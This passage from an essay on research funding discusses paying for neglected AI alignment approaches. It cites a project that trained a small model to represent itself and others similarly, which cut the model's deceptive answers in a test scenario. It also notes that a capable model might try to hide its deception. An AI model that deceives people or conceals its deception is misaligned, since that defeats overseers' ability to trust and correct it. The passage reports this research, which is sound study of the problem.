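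A funder can encourage the stubbornness that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend by paying people to stay with an approach that others have ignored or abandoned. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, has pursued an agenda it calls "neglected approaches" since 2023. One of its projects uses an idea from the neuroscience of empathy to train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. In results from 2024, this training reduced a small model's deceptive answers in a simple test scenario from 73.6% to 17.2%, with no measured loss of general ability.

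That result is encouraging for an unusual idea, but a simple scenario is weak evidence about a capable model that is trying to hide its deception. It also can't show whether neglected approaches are a better use of money than popular ones. To learn that, a funder would have to track every project it paid for, including those that produced nothing, and compare them with conventional projects of the same size. Many of the neglected projects would probably fail. If each approach had a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, a funder would have to support 14 of them to have a better than even chance of at least one success.
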